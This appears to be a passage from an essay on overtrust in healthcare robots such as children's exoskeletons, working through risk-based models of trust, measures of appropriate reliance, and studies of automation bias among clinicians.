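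That is not yet evidence of overtrust, since padding does make a fall less harmful. The mothers' reasons are more informative. Morrongiello and Major sorted them by whether a mother thought the gear prevented injury completely or only made it less likely or less severe. For cycling, an average of 91% of a mother's reasons were of the first kind, and for swimming, in-line skating and sledding the averages were between 76% and 82%. No helmet or life jacket prevents every injury, so a mother satisfies the capability clause if she allows more risk because she thinks the gear does. A mother who knows that the gear cannot prevent every injury can satisfy the mitigation clause, but only if she allows too much risk. Morrongiello and Major did not report the same imbalance for climbing, the activity closest to the jungle gym.

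The study recorded only what mothers said they would allow. Each mother also answered for both conditions, which may have encouraged her to give different answers. Morrongiello and Major argue that mothers who wanted to seem careful would have hidden any extra tolerance for risk, but their argument doesn't rule out the possible effect of asking the two questions together.

Children may also choose to take more risks themselves. *Understanding children's injury-risk behavior* (2007) describes an experiment in which children aged seven to twelve ran a hazardous obstacle course once with safety gear and once without. It reports that wearing the gear can lead to more risk taking. A child in an exoskeleton could therefore take more risks than her parents have allowed, even if they have already allowed too many.

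Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. One possible standard is that a risk is too great if the parent would refuse it after learning what the robot can and can't do. This usefully separates overtrust from recklessness. A father who knows that the frame won't break a fall, and lets his daughter climb anyway, may be reckless but is not mistaken about the frame. However, the standard makes the mitigation clause narrower than its wording, because it leaves out the father who allowed ten flights of stairs in a frame he understood.

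A more serious weakness of the parent's own standard is that the child bears the risk. An adult patient may be entitled to risk his own knees, but parents are supposed to decide in the child's interest. In their 2017 chapter, Borenstein and colleagues ask how far a child's self-determination should give way to beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good, and note that the answer varies with age, experience and physical and mental well-being. For example, a sixteen-year-old who wants to climb with her friends has a stronger claim to decide than a six-year-old.

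The manufacturer could set the limit instead. Ekso Bionics, which makes exoskeletons, warns that its devices "are not intended for sports or stair climbing". That limit is clear, but the company set it without knowing the child. Borenstein and colleagues judge the risk by the abilities of the child and the machine, which is also an outside standard and leaves out what the child might gain. A therapist who knows both the child and the device is probably the best judge, though two therapists could well disagree. Researchers who claim that parents accept too much risk should therefore say who set the limit.

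### Different remedies

Parents who imagine that a robot has a function it lacks need someone to correct them, as Ekso Bionics does with its warning about stairs. The jungle-gym parents need to hear that the frame will not catch their child. A general reminder to be careful would not correct their mistake, because they probably think they are already being careful.

The same statement would not help the girl in the ploughed field, who is right that her frame steadies her. She needs to know how much it helps, and Morrongiello and Major recommend telling parents that safety gear reduces the risk of injury but doesn't eliminate it. But a child crossing a field is unlikely to weigh how well the frame protects her. Limiting what she attempts would be more reliable, for instance by keeping her on level ground or requiring an adult to walk beside her. The overexerted patient who knows that the motors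 are helping also needs a limit on how long he walks. A patient who thinks the frame has cured him needs someone to correct that belief first, or he may ignore the limit.

To choose between these remedies, a therapist has to know what the person believes, and could find out by asking. When a mother allowed more risk with safety gear, Morrongiello and Major's interviewer asked her why. A therapist could ask a parent what would happen if the child fell in the exoskeleton. If the parent says the frame would catch the child, the therapist can correct that false belief. If the parent says the child might get hurt but is less likely to fall, the therapist and parent can agree on where the child may go.

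Borenstein and colleagues suggest designing the robot to work only when a caregiver is nearby or has given permission, to require the user to press a button from time to time, or to refuse certain tasks. They also suggest letting parents choose to receive fewer notices once the robot seems reliable. That might undo some of the benefit, since they warn in the same chapter that people tend to discount the possibility of failure when a system is reliable.

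Limits on use can also take away much of a device's value. In *Users with spinal cord injury experience of robotic Locomotor exoskeletons*, people who had used exoskeletons described the need for a companion as the biggest limitation. One of them also recalled missteps in which only a companion's catch prevented a fall, so the requirement had a purpose. CDC's *Industrial Exoskeletons* recommends that workplaces use exoskeletons only for risks they cannot feasibly remove in other ways. At home, that would mean considering a handrail or a downstairs bedroom before relying on an exoskeleton on the stairs. But this advice is for workers who can already walk, while a family may want the exoskeleton so that their daughter can go upstairs like everyone else.

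Borenstein and colleagues consider a robot that deliberately fails so that its user stays alert. A badly timed failure can cause the injury it is supposed to prevent, as in their example of a child climbing a ladder in an exoskeleton. If the exoskeleton stops working before she starts, she may be frustrated but can't fall from a height. If it stops when she is halfway up, it will almost certainly injure her. The robot would therefore have to recognise a ladder before she stepped on it. Parents who wrongly believed it could do so might leave her alone near one, and would then satisfy the capability clause because of a feature meant to prevent overtrust.

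## Overtrust as a mistaken estimate of risk

Whether somebody accepts too much risk because of a robot depends on how large the risk is and how much risk that person is willing to take. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) include both quantities in the model of trust they present in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*. Most of their experiments concern robots that guide people out of buildings, but they also had home healthcare in mind. The parts of the model are enough to build a numerical definition of overtrust, though they don't use it to define overtrust themselves.

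### Trust as a belief about risk

The model has a trustor, who trusts, and a trustee, on whom the trustor depends. Either can be a person or a robot. Trust is the trustor's belief that the trustee will act in a way that reduces the trustor's risk, when the trustor has put something at risk. Wagner and colleagues adapted this definition from Mayer and colleagues and from Lee and See. They replaced "vulnerability" with "risk" because risk has a more precise definition that a robot can compute. They preferred "belief" to "willingness" or "attitude" because game theorists already use beliefs to estimate what another party will do.

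Their main example is the trust fall, a game in which one person leans backwards and another catches them. The danger depends on the catcher, who may be weak or distracted by laughing. It also depends on the person leaning, who may have a bad back, and on the ground, which may be grass or covered in broken glass. For the girl in the exoskeleton, the corresponding factors would be the frame's motors, the strength of her legs and the steepness of the stairs.

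The trustor moves first and chooses between a trusting action and a no-trust action. The trustee then either maintains the trust or violates it. In the father's case, the trusting action is to let his daughter climb wearing the exoskeleton, and the no-trust action is to carry her. If she climbs, the exoskeleton either holds her up or fails. The calculation uses only the probability of failure, so it still applies to an exoskeleton, which doesn't choose whether to fail.

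The loss is the difference between the trustor's outcome if the trustee maintains the trust and the outcome if the trustee violates it. For the father, this is the difference between seeing his daughter reach the top and seeing her fall. Wagner and colleagues then use a standard formula:

risk = the sum, over everything that could go wrong, of loss × probability

Losses can be financial, physical or emotional, and one decision can involve several kinds. The father might add a second term for the chance that a stumble frightens his daughter so badly that she won't wear the frame again.

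The trustor compares the result with a variable, θ (theta), which is most naturally read as a limit, so that the trustor takes the trusting action if the risk is no higher than θ. Wagner and colleagues call θ the person's "risk-aversion", which is confusing on this reading because a more risk-averse person would have a lower θ. Each limit applies to one type of risk at one moment. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a wealthy person who takes risks with money but avoids relationships because of the emotional risk.

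Wagner and colleagues state explicitly that the trustor decides based on perceived risk, whatever the actual risk is. This makes the model useful for studying overtrust. A father could do the multiplication correctly and still make a bad decision because he started with the wrong probability.

### When a situation requires trust

Wagner and Arkin (2011) recognised situations that demand trust by using outcome matrices, which are tables of what each party gets from each combination of actions. The 2018 model has four conditions for such a situation, plus the assumption that the trustor acts without knowing what the trustee will do.

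1. If the trustor takes the trusting action, the outcome depends on the trustee. Once the girl is on the stairs, what happens to her depends on the frame. The possible loss must also be large enough to affect the decision.
2. If the trustor takes the no-trust action, the outcome doesn't depend on the trustee. If her father carries her, it makes no difference how good the motors are.
3. The trustor does best if the trustee maintains the trust, less well by not trusting, and worst if the trustee violates the trust. The father would like his daughter to climb by herself, but he would rather carry her than see her fall.
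4. The trustor believes that the trustee is sufficiently likely to maintain the trust.

These conditions exclude people who have no choice. If a robot lifts a patient out of bed whether or not he agrees, he doesn't trust it in this sense and so can't overtrust it. The same is true of a small child whose parents put her in an exoskeleton without asking. Wagner and colleagues also think trustors must recognise that they have an alternative, though they admit there are "shades of gray", since social pressure can make leaning back feel like the only option. This matters in care, where patients often follow instructions without thinking of refusing. If a mother lets her son use an exoskeleton everywhere because the hospital supplied it, and never considers doing otherwise, she may be taking a serious risk without trusting the device.

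In care, the no-trust action is rarely free of risk, although Wagner and colleagues describe it as an option that requires none. The father might drop his daughter, and a patient who refuses an exoskeleton may fall without it. These cases can still satisfy the second condition, which only requires that the outcome not depend on the trustee.

### Testing the conditions with stories

Wagner and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers would recognise trust where the model predicts it. They recruited 128 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them twelve short stories about Alice and Bob. Each story involved an investment, a navigation task or a hiring decision. It gave the outcome of each combination of choices and ended with one character's decision. Participants then said whether that decision indicated trust.

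Some of the stories met the conditions, and others broke at least one. In one kind of no-trust story, every outcome was the same. In others, the outcome depended only on the trustor or only on the trustee. In inverted stories, the trustor did best if the trustee violated the trust.

Participants agreed with the model in 93% of 640 responses to the trust stories and 66% of 896 responses to the no-trust stories. The correlation between the model's predictions and their answers was 0.592, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 perfect agreement. Wagner and colleagues report 1,920 responses in total, but the two groups add up to 1,536, which is also what 128 people reading twelve stories each would produce. Probably only the total is wrong, because the correlation calculated from the percentages and 1,536 responses is about 0.59.

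Participants saw trust in about a third of the no-trust stories, which don't meet the model's conditions for trust. Wagner and colleagues first give 66% as the agreement for all the no-trust stories, but later give it for just one type, in which only the trustee's choice affects the outcome. They suggest that people invented reasons for or against trust when a story was hard to relate to ordinary life. People may also use the word "trust" more broadly than the model does. For example, many would say that an unconscious patient's family "trusts" the surgeon even if there is only one surgeon in the building.

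The test is good evidence that the conditions pick out clear cases of trust, but much weaker evidence for the parts of the model that matter to overtrust. None of the story types isolated the fourth condition, the trustor's belief about what the trustee will do, and overtrust usually involves a mistake in that belief. Participants also judged other people's decisions, so their answers can't show that anyone multiplies a loss by its probability before deciding.

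### From trust to overtrust

In the conference paper *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (2018), Wagner uses the risk equation to break overtrust into the factors that influence it. He describes overtrust as a person's failure to calibrate trust to the true risk. Taken literally, this definition includes people who trust too little. The September 2018 column by Borenstein, Howard and Wagner avoids this problem by counting only underestimates of risk.

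Adding the limit from the 2018 model gives a stricter rule. It is a reconstruction, which the three authors of the model do not state in their article. A person who takes the trusting action overtrusts the robot when

perceived risk ≤ limit < true risk

and the gap arises because the person has underestimated the probability, the loss or both. They go ahead because the risk seems acceptable, but would have refused if they had known its true size.

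The rule excludes mistakes that don't change the decision. If a father's limit is 2 and he estimates a risk of 1.5 as 0.5, he is wrong, but he would have let his daughter climb even if he had estimated it correctly. The column's definition, but not the rule, would count him as overtrusting the frame. Two errors can also cancel out. A father who thinks a fall is half as likely as it really is, but would be twice as bad, estimates the risk correctly.

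Like the two-part definition, the rule excludes the father whose daughter now sleeps downstairs, because trust in this model requires him to have put something at risk. But the rule is wider than that definition because it also covers mistakes about how severe the loss would be. Suppose a mother knows exactly how often her child's exoskeleton topples, but expects a fall to cause a bruise, although the weight of the frame makes a broken wrist more likely. She doesn't credit the exoskeleton with a function it lacks, and may not expect it to protect her child from anything. She could still accept a risk she would have refused if she had known how bad the fall would be.

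The rule uses the limit of the person who decides, so it is in effect the parent's own standard expressed in numbers. It has the same weakness as that standard when a child bears the risk.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a fall counts as 100 on some scale of harm, and that each person accepts an expected harm of no more than 2. They will then accept at most a 2% chance of a fall. In terms of the fourth condition, they must be at least 98% sure that the robot will keep its wearer upright.

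The capability clause applies when the father believes that the exoskeleton can detect the edge of a step and correct his daughter's balance, although it can do neither. He puts the chance of a fall on one flight at 0.01, so the risk seems to be 100 × 0.01 = 1, and he lets her climb. The true chance is 0.10, so the true risk is 10, five times his limit, and he would have carried her if he had known.

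Under the mitigation clause, the device does help. An adult patient walking without it would have 0.02 falls every 10 minutes on average, so a 10-minute walk carries a risk of 2, which is his limit. The device halves the rate to 0.01, but he believes it cuts the rate to a tenth, or 0.002, and walks for an hour. He expects 0.012 falls and a risk of 1.2, but the true figures are 0.06 falls and a risk of 6.

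A calibrated user, who knew the device halved the rate, would walk for 20 minutes, keeping the risk at its old level of 2. The mistaken patient could walk for 100 minutes before his estimate of the risk reached the limit, so an hour seems cautious to him.

| Situation | Average number of falls | True risk | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight of stairs in the exoskeleton | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
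| Walking for 10 minutes without the device | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Walking for 20 minutes with it, calibrated user | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Walking for 60 minutes with it, mistaken user | 0.06 | 6 | 1.2 |

The average number of falls in an hour, 0.06, is slightly higher than the probability of at least one fall, about 5.9%, because someone could fall twice.

The device reduces the danger of the hour's walk, which would carry a risk of 12 without it. But the patient would never have walked that long without the device, and his risk is now three times what he used to accept. A study comparing falls per minute would show that the device made him safer, but a count of his falls over several months would probably show the opposite.

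The calibrated user also behaves as risk homeostasis predicts, since she ends up with the same risk she started with. The model doesn't require users to return to their original level of risk, though. They may stop well short of the limit because they are tired or have reached the shop.

### Mitigation is already part of trust

In both cases the person underestimates the probability of a fall, and the formula treats them alike. In this model, the two-part definition's separate ways of overtrusting a robot are different reasons for underestimating that probability.

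The mitigation clause also adds less than it seems to, because Wagner and colleagues define all trust as a belief that the trustee will mitigate a risk. Someone who does a trust fall, for example, accepts a risk because they expect another person to reduce it. Expecting the robot to mitigate the risk is therefore part of trusting it, and only the words "too much" distinguish overtrust from trust. Aroyo and colleagues' paraphrase omits those words, which leaves it close to Wagner and colleagues' definition of trust.

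The capability clause then describes one cause of excessive trust, in which the robot lacks a function that the person expects to protect them. The clause remains useful because this cause is often easier to establish. A therapist can show that the father is wrong if she knows that the exoskeleton cannot detect steps, but to show that the patient is wrong, she needs to know how much the device reduces falls and how much he thinks it does.

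### What the calculation needs and what it omits

Nobody is likely to know the true chance that a particular child will fall on a particular staircase in an exoskeleton, and a parent can't easily find out by watching. If the chance of a fall were 0.10 on each flight, the father would still see ten successful climbs in a row about 35% of the time, and they might well convince him that the frame was safe. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.01, he would need to see about 300 climbs without a fall, assuming the risk stayed the same each time. It probably wouldn't, because the girl might get stronger and would sometimes be tired. So unless the robot plainly lacks a function, a researcher may know no better than the parent whether the parent's estimate is too low.

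The limit is also hard to measure. Wagner and colleagues regret that they didn't record participants' attitudes to risk before their experiments. Without such a measure, a choice has more than one explanation. If a mother allows a climb with a true risk of 10, she may have a limit of 2 and think the risk is 1, or she may know the true risk and have a limit of 15. She overtrusts the exoskeleton only in the first case. A researcher would have to ask her how likely and how bad she thought a fall would be, and how much risk she would accept, preferably before she made the decision.

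A robot would face the same problem. Wagner and colleagues want robots to recognise when people trust them too much and to discourage those people from putting themselves in danger. They have shown only that a robot can use the conditions to recognise trust in a simple game. In each round, a Nao robot invested up to four chips with a human partner, the investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. One type of partner returned everything in the sixth round, trusting the robot to invest more in the next. When the robot used the conditions, it recognised this as trust and raised its investment, and both players earned six chips a round. Without the conditions, it did not recognise the trust, and it earned four chips a round while the partner earned two.

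The experimenter played every partner, in different costumes and with fixed strategies, so the result shows little more than that the program can work. Detecting overtrust would be harder. An exoskeleton might have good data on its own failures and might sense that its wearer was on a staircase, but it would have no data on what her father believed about it.

The benefits of taking a risk need separate treatment. They appear in the third condition, since the trustor must prefer successful trust to not trusting, but the comparison between risk and limit doesn't take account of how large the benefit is. According to *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, game-theoretic models assume that people compare the value of trusting with the value of the status quo. For the father, the status quo is carrying his daughter. Call the advantage of a successful climb over carrying her G, the loss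 if she falls L, and the chance of a fall p. He gains G if the frame works and ends up with G − L if it fails, so on average he gains

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − L) = G − p × L

The climb is therefore worth allowing whenever the risk, p × L, is smaller than G. On this view, the acceptable risk depends on what the climb is worth, so a parent could reasonably accept more risk for a daughter's first trip upstairs with her friends than for a trip to fetch a jumper.

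This can change who counts as overtrusting a robot. Suppose every 10 minutes of walking is worth 1.5 to the patient in the example. An hour is then worth 9, which is more than the true risk of 6. The walk was a good decision, even though he badly misjudged the device and took three times the risk his fixed limit allows. He overtrusted the device if "too much risk" means more than his limit, but not if it means more than the benefit justifies.

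People may also decide without weighing risks. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust Versus Rationality*, based on work on economic games, that people trust one another partly because they believe they should, and think less about gain and loss than economic models assume. A parent probably feels no such duty towards an exoskeleton, but may feel one towards the therapist who recommended it. Wagner and colleagues' own evidence is mixed. In a staged evacuation, most people followed a robot that had already made mistakes, although the model had predicted they would not. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people in emergencies may not deliberate, and may not notice that they have another option. If so, those people couldn't have underestimated the risk, because they never estimated it, and the reconstructed rule doesn't apply to them, however dangerous it was to follow the robot.

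## How overtrust differs from reliance

People who follow a robot without estimating the risk rely on it, even if they have no particular belief about how well it works. Someone can also greatly overestimate a robot and never use it. A researcher who uses the two-part definition therefore has to establish separately what people believe about the robot and whether they rely on it.

### Belief and behaviour

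Lee and See give several reasons why people don't always rely on machines they trust. An operator may have no time to switch the machine on, or may decide that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether someone uses the machine. For example, a nurse may trust a lifting robot but still lift a patient with a colleague, because fetching the robot takes ten minutes.

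In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone with little trust in a system may have to rely on it anyway. For example, a man whose bedroom hoist has stuck twice this year might rightly expect it to stick again, but still use it every morning because his wife can't lift him and there is nobody else to help.

| | The person relies on the device | The person does not rely on it |
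|---|---|---|
| **Trust is calibrated** | A patient rightly distrusts his hoist but uses it because nobody else can lift him. | A father knows that the exoskeleton can't sense steps, so he carries his daughter upstairs. |
| **Trust is excessive** | A father wrongly believes that the exoskeleton can sense steps, so he lets his daughter climb in it. | A nurse wrongly believes that a lifting robot can never drop anyone, but it is too far away, so she lifts by hand. |

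The patient with the hoist has calibrated trust because his low opinion of it is accurate. Lee and See use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of what a machine can do, so they wouldn't say he distrusts the hoist, although most people would. The table omits people whose trust is too low, who are likely to leave a useful device unused.

The nurse overtrusts the robot by Lee and See's definition but not by the two-part definition, because she has accepted no risk. The table also simplifies reliance, which Lee and See say is often a matter of degree. A girl who grips the handrail while climbing in the frame relies on the frame less than one who climbs with her hands full.

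Some evidence suggests that trust and reliance can change by different amounts. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of people using AI to make decisions. In the only one that deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, their reliance fell less than their trust ratings. In another, telling people that the stakes were high affected the trust they reported more than it affected their reliance. This is thin evidence, and changes in trust and reliance are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. It isn't obvious whether losing half a point on a five-point trust scale is more or less than following the advice 10% less often. Still, a researcher who measured only one in these studies would have had an incomplete picture of the other.

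### Appropriate reliance

Lee and See treat misuse and disuse as examples of inappropriate reliance. Appropriate reliance therefore means relying on a machine where it does the job well enough, and not relying on it where it doesn't. Lee and See argue that appropriate reliance depends only "in part" on how well people's trust matches the machine's capabilities.

Whether a machine works well enough to rely on depends on the alternative. Wisniewski and colleagues judge a decision to use a machine by comparing what would happen with it and without it. On this view, the man's reliance on his hoist may be appropriate, because a hoist that sometimes sticks may be better than staying in bed all day. If a neighbour offered to help lift him every morning, the same hoist might no longer be good enough.

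Wisniewski and colleagues also point out that someone can judge a machine accurately and still be wrong to use it. Their example is a driver who knows how good her navigation system is but underrates her own ability to find the way. In care, a woman recovering from a stroke might know exactly how often her exoskeleton stumbles but not realise that she would now fall less often with a walking stick. Her trust in the exoskeleton is calibrated, but her reliance on it is inappropriate. Conversely, a father who wrongly thinks his exoskeleton can climb stairs, but happens to use it only on level floors, overtrusts it but relies on it appropriately.

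For advice from machines, researchers have a way of measuring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis trace it to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, and found it in about half of the studies they reviewed. A participant makes a judgement, sees the machine's advice and then makes a final judgement. The researchers already know the right answer. They calculate two fractions, for which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. In words, they are:

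relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong at first, the advice was right and the person changed to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right at first, the advice was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

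Both fractions run from 0 to 1, and someone who always recognised which advice to follow would score 1 on each.

Suppose a physiotherapist has to decide whether each of 100 patients can safely walk in an exoskeleton without a helper. A computer program gives its own verdict after she has given hers. These numbers are invented:

| Physiotherapist's first judgement | Program's advice | Patients | What she does | Right at the end |
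|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Keeps her judgement | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Changes it for 15 patients | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps it for 4 patients | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her judgement | 0 |

Her RAIR is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, and her RSR is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. With the program's advice, her accuracy rose from 75 patients to 84, but she also gave up six correct judgements to follow its wrong advice. It helps to score her responses to right and wrong advice separately, because the accuracy figure alone doesn't show those six errors. If she had copied the program every time, she would have been right about 85 patients, one more than she was by deciding when to follow it. Her RAIR would then have been 1 and her RSR 0.

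An experiment with real participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the benefit of separate scores. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations did not make people measurably better at rejecting bad advice, although the overall score might suggest they did.

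RAIR and RSR leave out cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree because, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), agreement doesn't clearly show reliance. The physiotherapist had already misjudged the last five patients before she saw the advice. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, which would give 11 cases here instead of six. Leaving out the five may hide an effect of the advice, though. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so the physiotherapist might have caught some of her own mistakes if the program hadn't confirmed them.

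A low RSR doesn't show overtrust either. The physiotherapist and the program disagree about 30 patients, and the program is right about 20 of them. If she knows this but can't tell which 20, her best policy is to follow the program whenever they disagree. She would then have an RSR of 0, the worst possible score, even though her trust was perfectly calibrated. To find out whether she overtrusts the program, a researcher would also have to ask her how often she thinks it is right.

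These measures would be hard to use for most healthcare robots. They count every error equally, but leaving a patient alone who needs a helper might lead to a broken hip, while assigning an unneeded helper only wastes an hour. They also require a first judgement that the machine hasn't influenced, and a girl climbing stairs in an exoskeleton doesn't make one before each step. Even for advice from machines, the evidence comes mostly from people with little at stake, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers.

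### Outcomes are poor evidence of overtrust

If the hoist drops the man, he will have been hurt by a machine he relied on but did not overtrust. A calibrated user who keeps her walks short enough to stay within her limit can also fall, because she still faces a 2% risk. Investigators therefore cannot tell from a fall alone whether the patient overtrusted the device.

Overtrust may not explain most accidents. The worked example used invented risks of a fall, 2% for the calibrated walker and 10% for the child whose father misjudges the stairs. If 900 families were like the first and 100 like the second, there would be on average 18 falls among the calibrated families and 10 among the others. Nearly two-thirds of the falls would happen to people who judged the device correctly, even though overtrust makes a fall five times as likely.

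A safe climb does not rule out overtrust. By the same figures, 90 of the 100 overtrusting fathers will see their daughters reach the top safely. A clinic that looked for overtrust only among families who reported a fall would miss these 90 fathers, who may well let their daughters climb again.

A decision to rely on a machine is also poor evidence of overtrust, even if it turns out badly. People may follow a machine out of politeness or because they see no other choice, and in some experiments participants have followed a robot they had come to distrust. Researchers should therefore ask people what they believe, and ask before the outcome is known, because a father who has just watched his daughter fall on the stairs may misremember how safe he thought they were.

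### Overreliance, complacency and automation bias

Authors use "overreliance" in two senses. Parasuraman and Riley use it to mean relying on a machine when one shouldn't, which is misuse. It can also mean dependence, as when Borenstein and colleagues worry in their 2017 chapter that patients may become overreliant on an exoskeleton and, for example, be unwilling to try walking without it. They think this could happen because the device gives people new abilities or restores lost ones. Separately, they note that prolonged use of a healthcare robot might cause a patient's muscles to waste.

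A patient who refuses to walk without her exoskeleton doesn't necessarily overtrust it. She may know exactly what it can do and be mistaken only about her own legs, like the woman who would be safer with a stick. She may also be right that she can't walk unaided. Practising short distances without the exoskeleton, with a therapist beside her, would address her dependence. Telling her about its limits would not, and might frighten her out of walking at all. If her muscles weaken until she can't walk unaided, then, like the man with the hoist, she will have to rely on the device even after it becomes unreliable and she has stopped trusting it.

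Complacency means checking a machine less even though it still needs watching. It can result from overtrust, as when a mother stops looking in on her son because she thinks the bedside monitor never misses a fall. But a nurse with eight patients may know that a monitor misses some falls and still check it less often because she is busy.

People who tend to trust automation don't necessarily miss more of its failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which participants first completed a questionnaire on "complacency", here meaning their general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%. Lee and See cautiously suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. At the least, a clinic should not use a questionnaire like this one to predict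 which parents will stop checking.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine when other information contradicts it, whereas complacency is the failure to look for such information. Suppose a monitor shows a normal oxygen level for a child whose lips have turned blue. A complacent nurse doesn't look at the child. A nurse with automation bias sees the blue lips but gives them too little weight and believes the monitor.

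Aroyo and colleagues describe automation bias as thinking that technology "is more capable than it really is", which is nearly the same as overtrust in Lee and See's sense. The term "automation bias" is more useful if it refers only to deferring to the technology, since overtrust is just one possible cause of that. A junior doctor may defer to a program because she doubts herself, or because a mistake will be easier to defend if the program made it too.

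### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers have measured automation bias in healthcare mostly by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. For example, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors.

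Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the errors affected three of the six cases. The physicians who received them averaged a diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Patel calls this a reduction of 14 percentage points, but the averages differ by only 11.6, so the researchers probably adjusted the larger figure statistically. The physicians who received the errors were also 18.3 points less accurate in their first-choice diagnoses.

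The trial shows that a course in AI literacy and the freedom to ignore the advice did not fully protect these physicians from the program's errors, but it doesn't show how many of them gave up a correct diagnosis because of those errors. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so part of the gap may come from the other physicians having good advice on fewer cases, rather than from the errors misleading them. A third group with no advice would have separated these effects.

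Another experiment did include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

The largest effects come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures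 directly to practice, because the product didn't exist.

Whether the radiologists overtrusted the product depends on the definition. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which would happen less than 3% of the time with a product that was right only 70% of the time, as this one was afterwards. The radiologists therefore had good reason to think it was more accurate than that. Their trust still probably exceeded what the product could do, which is overtrust by Lee and See's definition.

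In all three experiments, the clinicians wrongly let a machine make a judgement they should have made themselves. They had to diagnose the case or read the mammogram whether or not they had the machine. The machine did not lead any of them to try something dangerous by making it seem safe, whereas the jungle-gym parents allow a climb they might otherwise have forbidden.

The two-part definition can still cover some clinical cases. If a physician sends a patient home because she wrongly believes that a program can rule out a blood clot, she accepts a risk on the patient's behalf, and the case satisfies the capability clause. But the patient already had the clot, and the machine's error leaves him untreated, whereas in the jungle gym example there is no danger until somebody acts on the false belief.

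This difference affects which safeguards might help. A physician can compare the program's suggestion with the patient's symptoms before acting on it, and hospitals often count on this check. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently, and the trial in Pakistan supports the warning. Parents usually have even less to check against. Unless they know how the exoskeleton works, they can't tell from what they see before the climb that it can't break a fall.

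### Robots and automation

Borenstein and colleagues claimed in 2018 that people who overtrust automation are rarely in real danger, which is hard to reconcile with their own chapter from the year before. They open the chapter by claiming that people tend to overtrust autonomous systems, and support this with a shipwreck and two air crashes. Air France flight 447 crashed into the ocean in 2009, killing all 228 passengers by the chapter's count. Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed on its approach to San Francisco in 2013, killing three people and injuring 180. Pilots who overtrust an aircraft's automation endanger themselves as well as everyone else on board.

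The Asiana crash is a better example of overtrust than the Air France crash. The chapter reports that American investigators found overreliance on automation played an important role in the Asiana crash, but it attributes the Air France crash to faulty airspeed measurements and the crew's confusion after the autopilot was off. A crew that relies on a false reading may be overtrusting an instrument, but this crew could not have been relying on the autopilot to fly the plane once it was off. Lee and See describe a clearer case, in which the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft.

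There are two ways to defend the 2018 claim. One is to limit it to factories, but then it would not distinguish robots from the aircraft and ships that Lee and See also discuss. The other is to argue that "rarely" may still be true, because memorable crashes show that overtrusting automation can kill people but not how often it does. But Borenstein and colleagues give no injury rate for either automation or robots, and without those rates nobody can say that overtrusting a robot is more dangerous than overtrusting an autopilot.

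The claim also misidentifies who is at risk. A physician who overtrusts a diagnostic program endangers her patient, not herself, just as parents who overtrust an exoskeleton endanger their child.

Some of the contrast holds, but it distinguishes particular devices and settings more than it distinguishes robots from automation. Physical contact matters because it leaves little time to correct a mistake. A physician can take time to reconsider a diagnosis, and the crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a whole day to notice that they were off course. When an exoskeleton loses its balance, its wearer may hit the floor within a second or so. This reason doesn't apply to healthcare robots that don't hold anybody up, such as those that carry medicines.

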